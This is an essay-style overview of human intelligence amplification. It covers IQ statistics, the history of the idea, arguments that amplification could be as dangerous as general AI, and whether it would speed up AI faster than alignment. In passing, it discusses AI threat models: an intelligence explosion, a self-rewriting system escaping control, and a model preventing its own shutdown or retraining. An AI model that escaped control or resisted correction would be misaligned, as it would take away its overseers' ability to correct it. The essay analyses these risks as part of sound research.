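# Human intelligence amplification as a route to general AI and as a danger without it

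## What intelligence amplification is and what is claimed about it

Intelligence amplification is any method that makes people better at solving problems by thinking. Coffee and schooling both count, and so would editing the genes of embryos or connecting a brain to a computer, if either worked. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence care mostly about the more ambitious methods. Some have argued that people could become far more intelligent before anyone builds a machine that matches the human mind, that these people would then build the machine sooner, and that they would be dangerous even if they never built it. Others think smarter people are the best chance of getting through the arrival of AI safely.

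General AI here means a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, uses "human-level AI" in much the same sense, for a system that can approximately reproduce everything a human can do. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. This definition doesn't specify what the mind is made of, so a heavily amplified person or a network of people and computers could in principle qualify.

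### Weak and strong amplification

Nearly all intelligence amplification so far has been weak. Commenters in *SRG 4* (2014), an online reading group's discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, put the average gain from correcting iodine deficiency at 3 to 4 IQ points. One commenter estimated that falling lead exposure had added perhaps 5 points to teenagers' scores between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Gains of that size matter a good deal for public health, but they do not produce people smarter than anyone now alive.

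Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who works on amplification and publishes as tsvibt, keeps the word "strong" for something much larger. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) it means a gain of about 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to take an average person to genius, or a genius to world class. (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.)

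Search engines fit this division awkwardly, because an intelligence test measures a person without tools. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. If so, desktop computers already counted as strong amplification by test scores alone. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) gives a reason for still calling such aids weak, which is that text editors and search engines take over some elements of thinking but leave the core activity inside the head, where nobody understands it well enough to repair or improve it.

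### The IQ scale

An IQ score ranks a person relative to a population. Test makers fit the scores to a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points, which determines how rare each score is.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
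| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 205 | 7 | 1 in 780 billion |

An average person who gained 30 IQ points would reach 130, a score many people already have. A gain of 50 points would bring them to 150, which about one person in 2,300 reaches. Someone already at 145 who gained 30 points would reach 175, and if the curve holds that far out, only a couple of thousand people alive score that high. Nobody knows whether it does, because test makers calibrate on samples of a few thousand people, too few to include anyone with a one-in-a-million score. The lower rows of the table are therefore extrapolation.

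Because the IQ curve falls so steeply, small gains can greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. If everyone gained 7.5 IQ points, which is weak amplification, the number of people above 160 would rise about sevenfold.

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* sets a much higher standard for "strong" amplification than the later essay does. It calls for many people seven standard deviations (105 IQ points) above the mean because, it argues, the present population cannot solve the philosophical problems raised by general AI in the few decades available. On a normal curve, the chance that even one such person exists among the roughly eight billion alive is about one in a hundred. It matters which standard a writer is using, because evidence that 30 points is feasible does little to show that 105 is.

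IQ also leaves out much of what Benson-Tilsen means by intelligence, which is the ability to solve problems where thinking is the bottleneck. This includes wisdom, good judgement, creativity, political charisma, taste and steadiness under stress, as well as mathematics and engineering, which tests measure better. It excludes kindness, conscientiousness, determination and emotional regulation. In practice the word comes to mean IQ, because IQ is fairly easy to measure and traits that are hard to measure are hard to increase. Benson-Tilsen concedes that this could distort the result of a programme, which might produce people who are brilliant at puzzles but no wiser than before. Higher scores also do not always mean greater ability. Average scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, as *SRG 4* notes, and psychologists still dispute how much of the rise came from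 better thinking and how much from familiarity with the kinds of task in the tests.

### The methods

Embryo selection means using predicted traits to choose which embryo to implant during fertility treatment, and germline editing means making heritable changes to the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm. Drugs would alter brain chemistry to improve attention, memory or learning. Brain implants would pass signals between a brain and a computer, or between two brains. Whole brain emulation would run a detailed software copy of a particular brain, which engineers could speed up or alter. AI assistants do parts of a person's intellectual work on request. Better-organised groups get more from their existing members' intelligence through quicker communication, sounder incentives and better ways of pooling knowledge.

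Two of these methods, brain emulation and AI assistants, fall between amplifying people and building machines. A working emulation of a human brain would itself meet the definition of general AI, and the *Overview* warns that even a partial success could be a major and dangerous advance towards it. On AI assistants, one participant in *SRG 4* proposed that a team of humans with ever better AI could grow in intelligence without limit, and another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

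### From Ashby to Vinge

The phrase "intelligence amplification" goes back to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who had in mind a machine rather than a cleverer person. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) noted that testers had found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200, so society could not expect a genius to solve the problems that had become too hard for it. He drew an analogy with the Romans, who might have thought of breeding stronger slaves to get more physical power, which the steam engine eventually supplied. A modern workman's muscles yield about a tenth of a horsepower, while the machines available to him supply a thousand. Multiplying an IQ of 100 by the same ratio, ten thousand, gives an IQ of a million. That number has no literal meaning because IQ is a scale of ranks, but it conveys Ashby's ambition.

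Ashby's proposed amplifier was a machine that selects. For Ashby, solving a problem means picking the right answer out of all the possible ones, and a small selection can set off a large one. Someone who decides between two plumbers makes a choice of one bit. The secretary who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a choice of 15.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 50,000. Similarly, a designer could briefly specify what counts as a solution and let a machine draw candidates from a random source, rejecting them until one fits. Such a machine could find answers its designer could not. The obvious obstacle is time, since hard problems have vastly more wrong answers than any device can reject one by one.

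The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted a partnership between people and computers instead. In 1957 he informally tracked his own work and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that computers take over this work while people set the goals and judged the results. Licklider already had the idea that amplification would come first and general AI afterwards, since he expected that machines alone would probably come to dominate thinking. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do militarily significant thinking unaided by 1980. That left roughly five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

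Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned the partnership into a research programme. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he set out to increase a person's capability to approach a complex situation, understand it and find solutions. He proposed to improve the whole system of a person together with tools, language, methods and the training to use them. To see how much thought depends on tools, he and his colleagues tried writing with a pencil tied to a brick, which was slower and less precise, and he speculated about how a civilisation with no better writing tool would have turned out. He credited Ashby with the term "intelligence amplifier", which he rejected at first and then accepted on the understanding that it implied no attempt to raise anyone's native intelligence. He planned to pursue the quickest gains first and use the added effectiveness to pursue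 the next ones.

The "intelligence explosion" that the British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 also depends on a loop in which each gain helps bring about the next. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and people would soon fall far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to control it.

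Good's reasoning does not obviously depend on the word "machine". A commenter in *SRG 4* replaced it with "person" throughout the passage, on the premise that improving people is also an intellectual activity, and asked whether the argument still worked. One person replied that it worked as well as the original, with the same caveats. Others objected that a person of unheard-of general ability would still lack the time and memory to master every field at once, and that being far cleverer than one's own kind may not be enough to make something cleverer still. A wasp that outthinks all other wasps, for example, might still be unable to do so. People also take about twenty years to grow up, so an intelligence explosion that ran through human generations would be slow.

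Vinge's essay brought the two traditions together. It lists four ways in which minds greater than human might appear:

- computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as superhuman entities;
- interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biology finds ways to improve the natural human intellect.

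Every route except the biological one depends on better computer hardware. Based on the hardware trend, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He used the name "intelligence amplification" for the work on networks and interfaces. Usage has since changed, and Benson-Tilsen treats genes and brains as the central cases and tools as marginal.

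### The argument in five premises

The case for regarding amplification as a danger on the scale of general AI runs as follows.

1. Strong amplification is possible.
2. It may arrive before general AI.
3. It would hasten general AI, since amplified people would be better at AI research.
4. Even without general AI, a lead in amplification could give some people power over all others.
5. The risks of amplification are therefore comparable to those of general AI.

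The conclusion has two independent supports. If general AI does follow, amplification will have helped bring its dangers closer. If general AI never arrives, the conclusion rests entirely on the claim about a lead, which depends heavily on the size of the gain. By the normal curve, a few hundred thousand people already have IQs above 160, and they do not rule everyone else. To give one group control, amplification would have to produce far more such people, concentrate them on one side, or exceed the existing human range. The word "comparable" is also imprecise. Permanent rule by an amplified elite would be a catastrophe, but human beings would still exist, and a writer who fears that general AI would kill everyone may not consider the two equally bad.

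Four views of the matter accept different parts of this argument.

| View | 1. Possible | 2. May come first | 3. Hastens general AI | 4. A lead gives power | 5. Comparable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification may come first and be as dangerous as general AI | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Amplification leads to general AI | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts; the main point | Leaves open | Only through the AI that follows |
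| General AI will come first | Can accept | Denies | Too late to matter | Too late to matter | Denies in practice |
| Amplified people would make the future safer | Accepts | Accepts as a real chance | Accepts in part | Doubts, expecting wide access | Denies |

Of the early writers, Vinge comes closest to accepting the whole argument. He called amplification an easier route than pure AI and warned that it might create a "rather sinister elite". People who think amplification leads to general AI have less reason to worry about such an elite, because its advantage might not last long. According to the summary in *SRG 4*, Bostrom's book holds that most routes to superintelligence, including human ones, probably end in machine superintelligence. People who expect general AI first can accept all the biological claims and still object that amplification would take too long, since a child born from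 a selected embryo needs two decades to reach a laboratory.

The most complicated position is that amplified people would make the future safer. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen expects amplification to lower the existential risk from general AI, but the sequel consists largely of reasons why it might raise that risk. One reason is that cleverer researchers help most where research is held up by a shortage of difficult ideas, and some AI research is like this. The dispute with the first two views is therefore about whether amplification would speed up AI research more than it would speed up work to make AI safe. That work includes alignment, which means making an AI's aims match what its makers or humanity want.

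Benson-Tilsen assumes that amplification will be open to everyone, arguing that restricting it would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. This assumption rules out the danger of an elite gaining a lead over everyone else. But the same essay expects equal access to genetic methods only in the medium term, after the expensive early stages of development, and a lead would exist during those early years.

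## The view that amplification may come first and be as dangerous as general AI

In a 1993 essay, Vinge argued that amplification was probably the easier route because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Building a thinking machine requires working out what a mind is and then constructing one, whereas someone trying to make a person cleverer can add to a working mind without fully understanding it. Vinge found a possible precedent in A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals.

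Most of the projects Vinge proposed were ordinary computing. People would enter chess tournaments with programs as partners, and office networks would make teams more effective than their members. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest of all and that people vastly underrated it. Amplification looked easy because none of these projects required a theory of intelligence. The chess project has not turned out as Vinge hoped, because programs became so strong that a human partner now adds little. He was more cautious about links to the brain. He wrote that a connection carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke victims, but that a link to the optic nerve at a million bits per second would need a huge web of precisely placed electrodes.

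Vinge also noted that amplification mostly goes unrecognised, since people who improve a network or a search tool rarely think of themselves as raising human intelligence. If so, governments might not prepare for it. But this applies mainly to tools, and the methods that might bring strong amplification are much easier to notice. In an interview with Gizmodo (2016), the futurist Michael Anissimov said that serious work would require deep neurosurgery and experimental implants that might cause seizures, insanity or death, and that most useful research of this kind is illegal.

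### The sinister elite

Vinge had hoped that amplification would be the safer route, since it would let people take part in the change, but he concluded that he could not promise this. The elite he warned of would be sinister because humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly. Much of that deadliness may be unnecessary in a modern economy, where losers can copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises, but the instinct remains. A mind built from scratch would not inherit it and might therefore be more benign.

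This argument is weak because it compares people as they are with an AI as it might be. Vinge claimed only that a created mind might be kinder, and in the same essay he named human extinction as one possible result of superhuman intelligence. Anissimov went further and called amplification much more unpredictable and uncontrollable than general AI has the potential to be. He argued that engineers could give an AI benevolent and stable motives if they programmed it properly, whereas amplified people might keep a merely human morality and use their intellects for hedonistic or even genocidal ends. But today's developers train their systems and then test how they behave, rather than writing motives into them. Anissimov did not compare a badly made AI with a badly chosen or damaged person, which would have been a fair comparison.

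He also guessed that AI would come first, because research on it is cheaper and cleaner. Yudkowsky, whose safety argument comes next, expected the same. Both support the claim that amplification may be as dangerous as general AI, but not the claim that it may come first.

### Sanity and malice

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) considered working on amplification early in his career but chose AI instead. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* explains why amplified people might be dangerous. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, within narrow limits. Small disturbances can upset the whole system, and a change in the balance of neurotransmitters (the brain's chemical messengers) can trigger schizophrenia. Evolution had no reason to build in the wide safety margins that a careful engineer would want before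 altering a mind. The farther an amplified brain departs from the ancestral design, the greater the risk that the person goes mad. If that person is also substantially smarter than any unamplified human, Yudkowsky counts the result as a global catastrophic risk.

The argument applies only to amplification above a certain level. Yudkowsky distinguished between raising an average person to an IQ of 140 and raising a Nobel laureate beyond the human range. If IQ follows a normal distribution, about 30 million people are already above 140, so one more with bad intentions would add almost no danger to the world.

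*Algernon's Law*, an early online essay, supports the idea that large gains in intelligence have drawbacks. If a simple mutation could greatly raise intelligence, it would probably have spread already, unless its side effects outweighed the benefit. But natural selection weeds out side effects that reduce the number of surviving offspring, and some of those matter less today. A brain that burns more energy was a serious burden when food was scarce but is a trivial one now, and a head too large for the birth canal is less of an obstacle where surgeons can perform caesareans. The argument gives a reason to expect side effects, but no particular reason to expect that madness would be one of them.

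Madness is also usually disabling. A person who cannot tell real threats from imagined ones will struggle to carry out a long and difficult plan, so Yudkowsky's argument needs a failure that corrupts someone's motives but leaves their competence intact. Anissimov suggested that very clever people often feel cut off from others, and that someone cleverer than everybody might suffer an "empathy break" and become a psychopath. He added that this person would be hard to convince that anything was wrong, because insanity seems perfectly sane from the inside. An empathy break would be the kind of failure the argument needs, but his case for it rests on impressions of how gifted people feel.

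The risk depends heavily on the method. Embryo selection chooses among genetic variants that healthy people already carry, so the first people it produced would have brains within the range that has existed before. A new drug or a dense web of electrodes offers no such assurance. Even the genetic route would leave the known range if it reached the target in Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, which is seven standard deviations above the mean. The *Overview* advises against going further, because changing the process that creates humans could cause many kinds of harm. Benson-Tilsen, who advocates amplification, thus accepts Yudkowsky's premise that the danger grows with distance from the known range.

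### Three harms that need no general AI

Even without general AI, amplified people could do harm on a very large scale if one of them caused a catastrophe, if a group of them came to rule everyone else, or if their values drifted away from those of other people.

**A catastrophe caused by one person or a small group.** When Yudkowsky asked how much damage an evil amplified person could do, he first suggested that the person might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. In that case, the harm would still depend on general AI. Without general AI, the person would need another weapon, such as an engineered disease, along with a laboratory, materials and time for tests. Intelligence speeds up some parts of that work more than others.

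The danger also grows with the number of amplified people. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100,000 would commit mass murder on a global scale if able to. A group of 1,000 amplified people would then have about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, and a group of a million would probably include about ten.

**A ruling elite.** Anissimov coined the name "Maximillian" for a leader who uses amplification to reach an unassailable position. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes a more detailed case, in which someone's mind is copied into a computer before human-level AI exists. The copy can run faster, add computing power and improve its own design, and each improvement makes the next easier to find. If this happens suddenly, one mind becomes superhuman while everybody else stays roughly where they were, and it may be able to stop others from following. The future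 then reflects one egoist's preferences. The scenario requires an emulated mind, which already counts as general AI, so it lends little support to the claim that people with better genes could gain the same power.

An elite could take over without planning to. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes an early group of amplified people who form a close community, take the same public positions and stop checking one another's mistakes, while the public trusts them too much. Benson-Tilsen mainly worries that such a group would win permission for reckless AI research, but the same misplaced trust could put its members in charge of an army or a central bank.

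Measures to stop an elite from gaining too much power may make it more likely that one person causes a catastrophe. Wide access to amplification would weaken any one group's advantage but increase the number of people able to do great damage. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) describes a similar dilemma for emulations. Making the technology open appears safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but may be more dangerous if those computers are unavoidably very insecure. Eckersley and Sandberg leaned tentatively towards openness.

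Amplification might change what people want, even if they begin with good intentions. The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), discussed amplifying a person as a way to get a superintelligence with decent motives. Repeated amplification could magnify a bias that was harmless at the start, or corrupt someone who had no obvious flaw. Danaher imagined a super-rational person who becomes convinced that bringing people into existence is wrong and that humanity ought to end. Vinge had a milder version of the same worry. He wrote that a mind that lives indefinitely must keep growing, and may eventually have little fellow-feeling for the person it once was. A commenter on the *Overview* wrote that nobody knows how to scale up an intelligence, human or machine, while keeping its preferences fixed.

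Values can also drift without anyone changing their mind. The economist Robin Hanson considered a world of emulated people in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Because copying would be fast and cheap, the people most willing to copy themselves would soon outnumber the rest, and natural selection would again shape human values. Hanson expected most of these people to value life even when it was hard or short. Wages would fall as their numbers grew, although total wealth would rise.

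Drift is the hardest of the three harms to judge. People's values change as they grow up, and they usually approve of the result, so a change alone is not evidence of damage. The dangerous changes are those that other people would have good reason to fear and no way to reverse.

### Amplified people and AI compared

Whether these harms are "comparable" to those of general AI depends largely on whether the amplified person is still made of flesh.

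| | Person with altered genes | Emulated person | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Human | Human, unless someone edits the copy | Whatever its training produces |
| Copying | Impossible for an adult mind | Quick and cheap | Quick and cheap |
| Speed of thought | Close to that of other people | Depends on hardware | Depends on hardware |
| Numbers | Grow with births | Grow with hardware | Grow with hardware |
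| Needs from society | Food, upbringing, income, colleagues | Power, chips, repairs | Power, chips, repairs |

Writers disagree most about starting values. Yudkowsky now stresses the advantages of beginning with a human. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page in the online companion to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes people as "pre-aligned". Modestly amplified people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI trained to sound human might have very different motives. According to the page, the fear of a power grab is entirely reasonable, but the problems should be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work within a well-designed institution. A government racing its rivals might meet none of those conditions.

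Vinge and Yudkowsky are partly describing different outcomes. Human motives have produced many tyrants, but a tyrant normally wants living subjects, while an AI with alien aims might have no use for people. Based on their starting values, amplified humans seem more likely to oppress humanity than to destroy it, although one could come to favor human extinction, as Danaher imagines.

The other differences mostly make AI more dangerous than people with altered genes. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists faster hardware, the ability to redesign its own algorithms, easy copying, transfer of skills and perfect co-operation as advantages a digital mind might have over a human. The list covers emulated people as well as AIs. A thousand copies of one ruthless mind could share a single aim, but a thousand amplified people would have different parents,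 friends and ambitions, so some would probably report the others.

Speed widens the gap between AI and amplified humans. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human brain would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. Even without such extreme speed, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, forecasts that AI able to replace human researchers will compress decades of progress into years or months, when a child with altered genes would still be learning to talk.

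Society would have some control over amplified people, because they would need schools, wages and the co-operation of others, and the police could arrest them. Benson-Tilsen warns, however, that a society built for ordinary people may be poor at noticing when much cleverer people are lying or mistaken, and poor at punishing them. Amplified people would also have rights, and could vote, own companies and hold office from the start. An AI company can shut down or retrain a model if it notices the problem in time and the model cannot prevent it, but nobody may lawfully do the equivalent to a person who has committed no crime.

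### Smaller and slower

The natural objection is that amplified people pose the same kinds of danger as AI, only smaller and slower. The slower pace would give prices time to fall, other countries time to copy the method and lawmakers time to respond. Amplification could take decades to produce results. *New cause area*, a 2026 essay in favour of funding it, weighs the benefit of having those results in 40 years instead of 50. Almost any elite that took so long to appear would face rivals, and human extinction would be unlikely.

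The best reply is that permanence matters more than speed. Bostrom counts a repressive world regime as an existential risk even if humanity survives, because the regime could allow only a small part of what the future might have held. If such a regime were permanent, it would matter little whether it took a week or a century to establish. Latecomers to genetic amplification also cannot catch up simply by spending more, since most methods do nothing for people already born. A country that began ten years late would have its first amplified adults ten years late.

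The reply shows that the worst outcome could be about as bad as one from general AI, but it does much less to show that it is as likely. A slow takeover must survive elections, defections, foreign competition and the deaths of its founders, each of which gives opponents another chance to stop it, whereas a fast AI might give them one chance or none. So for people amplified through their genes, "comparable" fairly describes the worst case but probably exaggerates the overall risk. An emulated person who could be copied and sped up would come much closer to matching AI in both respects.

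## The view that amplification leads to general AI

People who think amplification leads to general AI worry more about what amplified people would build than about what else they would do. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that amplification "would hasten the day when machines overtake us", because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He did not expect amplified people to keep up afterwards, since machines can ultimately process far more information than any biological brain, even an enhanced one.

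Amplification could lead to general AI in three ways. Cleverer researchers could build it sooner, work on brain emulation could supply ideas for it, or people could attach so much machinery to themselves that the machinery ends up doing the thinking.

### Cleverer researchers

The route in which smarter researchers build general AI needs the fewest assumptions. It works whether people become smarter through genes, drugs or implants, and one amplified generation would be enough. If that generation built a machine that could improve itself, an intelligence explosion would not depend on another generation growing up.

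How much time amplified researchers would save depends on what slows AI research. Suppose 40 per cent of the time needed to reach general AI goes on finding ideas, and the rest on building data centres, running experiments and raising money. If amplified researchers found ideas ten times as fast and nothing else changed, the total time would fall by 36 per cent. If finding ideas took only 10 per cent of the time, the total would fall by 9 per cent.

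### Emulation that stops halfway

To emulate a brain, scientists would preserve it, cut it into thin slices, scan them under microscopes, trace the connections between the neurons, and simulate the resulting network on a computer using models of how neurons behave. A faithful copy requires every step to work, but someone who only wants a capable machine can take a few useful principles from the research.

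This is the basis of Bostrom's spill-over argument. In his book *Superintelligence*, he warned that a push towards emulation might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which imitates some features of the brain without accurately copying any particular brain. He thought this would be bad because programmers could succeed without understanding what they had built. In the article he compared them to a student who passes an exam by copying a classmate's answers. In 2017 Daniel Eth, an applied physicist at Yale, compared neuromorphic AI with emulation and AI built from scratch, and noted that Bostrom had ranked neuromorphic AI as the least safe of the three.

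*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a stronger version of the argument. It argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be quite bad, and that most programmes that made progress would stop within that range. In Bostrom's view, even complete success would not remove the danger, because the world would still face a second transition, from emulations to AI, which is ultimately more powerful.

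The spill-over argument has weakened over time, because recent AI has drawn little on the study of brains. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, neuroscience contributed perhaps 20 per cent of AI's major advances over the field's history, about 5 per cent over the past 15 years and almost none over the past five. Some well-known examples of its influence are also doubtful. Temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from the difference between successive predictions, came from behavioural psychology and mathematics, and neuroscientists found a matching signal in the brain's dopamine system nearly a decade later.

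The memo estimates that neuroscience will contribute about 3 per cent of future AI progress. An extra $100 million for emulation would equal about 7 per cent of one year's funding for the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2 per cent of a year, so the money would bring general AI forward by less than a day.

That figure is for one modest grant. Emulating a human brain would probably cost tens of billions of dollars, and if the effect grew in proportion to spending, $30 billion would bring general AI forward by seven or eight months. The average also includes a small chance of a much larger effect, since present methods might stall without an insight that can only come from studying the brain. The memo considers a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years, which would raise the contribution of neuroscience from 3 to 10 per cent. The spill-over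 is therefore a real drawback of emulation research, but probably a small one unless AI progress runs into serious trouble. The memo expects general AI to arrive before emulation research gets far, in which case the research would have little AI progress left to speed up.

### Machinery that takes over the thinking

Someone who thinks with the help of a machine can keep adding to the machine, while the brain stays the same size. If each does half the work at first and the machine's capacity doubles every two years, the machine will be doing about 99.9 per cent of the work after 20 years.

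The person might still set the goals, as Licklider hoped, but waiting for human decisions would increasingly hold up the work. If people account for a tenth of the time a task takes, speeding up the machine can make the whole task at most ten times as fast. A competitor who leaves people out doesn't face this limit. Someone with a brain implant could also stop taking part in decisions, if they found that its first suggestion was nearly always right and no longer checked it.

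In a more radical version, surgeons replace neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job until no biological tissue remains. The result would be an emulation, with no obvious moment at which a machine took the person's place.

Amplification matters less to this route than it first appears, because a device that could do 99.9 per cent of a brilliant person's thinking would be close to general AI even without a person attached. Amplification would mainly provide a reason to develop the device and paying customers for each improvement, both of which AI companies already have.

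### Which work would speed up most

Earlier AI would be less worrying if safety work sped up just as much. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, subtitled "Why it hurts", lists reasons to expect that it would not. Benson-Tilsen, who advocates amplification, wrote the list as an exercise in self-doubt and considers many of the reasons wrong or badly weighted as stated, but admits that some give real pause.

Amplification helps most where difficult ideas are scarce, so it favours exploratory AI research, which looks for new principles of intelligence. Such research is also hard to regulate, since people can do much of it on ordinary computers and in conversation, and a government would struggle even to define it. Research that scales up proven ideas gains less from extra intelligence because it depends more on money and chips. But its money and prestige may attract many of the amplified people, and the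 field has kept recruiting despite years of public warnings.

Amplification would probably help lawmaking least. Campaigners already know how to explain the dangers of AI, but doing so takes a lot of routine work. Officials have other concerns and need time to absorb the warning and negotiate a response. Most people already alive would gain little from amplification, so a parliament would deliberate at its usual speed while the researchers it was trying to regulate moved faster. Benson-Tilsen compares the result to tax evasion and media piracy, where enforcement can fail suddenly once the evaders get far enough ahead.

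However, regulators do not always have to outthink the people they regulate. A large data centre needs so much power and so many chips that inspectors can find it without understanding the research inside. Benson-Tilsen thinks scaling is the kind of research most likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given time, so a limit on computing power could address the most immediate danger. It would do much less to slow exploratory research, which brings general AI closer in the long run.

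Extra talent may also help alignment less than it helps the rest of AI research. Researchers trying to make AI more capable can test ideas on existing systems, and a better training method often works with many different designs, so many groups can make progress in parallel. In alignment, Benson-Tilsen argues, the most important problems may appear only in a real general AI, and progress often consists of learning why an approach cannot work. The closest comparison is the P versus NP problem in computer science, where researchers proved that whole families of argument could not settle the question. Anyone who had not mastered those results was likely to waste years on an approach that could not succeed. A thousand fairly clever newcomers would therefore add more to the rest of AI research than to alignment, where progress depends mainly on a few exceptionally clever people.

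This contrast is probably too sharp. Many alignment researchers now run experiments on existing models, work that many teams can do at once, although the results may not carry over to much more capable systems. The normal curve also weakens the argument. The 7.5-point gain would produce about seven times as many people above 160 but only about three times as many above 130. Exceptional talent, which alignment needs on Benson-Tilsen's own account, would therefore grow faster than moderate talent.

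The last reason is that rivals might speed up AI development in response to amplification. An AI company might do so because it expected amplified people to replace it or ban its work, and a government might do so if another country developed amplification and refused to share it. A country that falls behind in genetic amplification cannot catch up quickly by spending more, but it can spend more on AI at once. This race could begin as soon as the first amplified children were born, about twenty years before any of them could work on alignment.

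### Why equal speed is not enough

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI, was more worried about general acceleration. He argued that powerful amplification would spread widely and speed up economic growth and science as a whole. He leaned, with regret, towards the view that a world with slower growth has a better chance of making AI safe. He also doubted that alignment required people with IQs above 200. He estimated that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could solve it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not racing against the easier task of building unsafe AI.

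In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI* (friendly AI, an older name for aligned AI), Yudkowsky (2013) made a similar argument about growth. According to the summary in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, each insight in safety work depends more heavily on earlier ones, so the work is harder to divide among many people and benefits less from economic growth.

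In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, showed that growth could do harm even if it sped up work on safe and unsafe AI equally. Suppose unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and the world does 10 units a year, while safe AI takes 2,000 units and the world does one a year. Without growth, unsafe AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5 per cent a year, it arrives in about 35. Safety researchers will have done 100 of their 2,000 units when unsafe AI arrives in either case, but growth removes about 65 years in which a change in public opinion or funding might have altered the balance.

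Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that Yudkowsky's case depended on many claims that were unlikely to all be true, including that AI would come quite soon and that a theory of stable goals would decide whether it was safe. The argument about amplification avoids one weak point, because amplification would affect research directly and not through the economy. It still assumes that alignment is a distinct body of work that must be complete before general AI arrives.

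The effect of amplification depends heavily on how much it speeds up alignment relative to general AI. Suppose, for illustration, that at today's pace alignment needs another 50 years and general AI another 30. If amplification doubles the speed of both, alignment takes 25 years and general AI takes 15. General AI still comes first, and institutions have half as long to prepare. A treaty that takes 20 years to negotiate would be ready before general AI at today's pace, but five years too late with amplification.

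For alignment to finish first, amplification must speed up alignment research by more than about 1.67 (50/30) times as much as it speeds up AI research. If AI research went twice as fast, alignment research would have to go more than 3.3 times as fast. These figures assume that amplified people start work today. The required ratio rises with each year of delay, because general AI will be closer to completion when they start.

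| Amplified people start work | AI work left, at today's pace | Alignment work left, at today's pace | Advantage alignment needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30 years | 50 years | 1.67 times |
| In 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 2 times |
| In 20 years | 10 years | 30 years | 3 times |
| In 25 years | 5 years | 25 years | 5 times |

Starting amplification late also limits the harm. If amplification doubled both speeds after 20 years, general AI would arrive in year 25 instead of year 30, so only five years would be lost.

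### Whether amplified people would build it

The race depends on people continuing to build AI as fast as they can. Amplified people could choose to slow AI research while alignment research continued. In the example, halving the speed of AI research would put general AI 60 years away, and alignment research would finish first without speeding up.

Benson-Tilsen gives two reasons to hope for this in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. The first is that cleverer researchers may see the danger sooner. Someone who understands exponential growth well can recognize the danger in a pandemic's first thousand cases, when other people see only a small number. Similarly, a sufficiently clever AI researcher might understand that a system able to rewrite itself could escape control. Clever people also deceive themselves, but Benson-Tilsen thinks this becomes harder as a danger becomes more concrete, and that understanding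 a danger makes it more concrete. The second reason is that today's AI researchers can dismiss warnings from outsiders who know less than they do, but would find it harder to ignore a large group of plainly more capable and better informed people who nearly all said the same thing.

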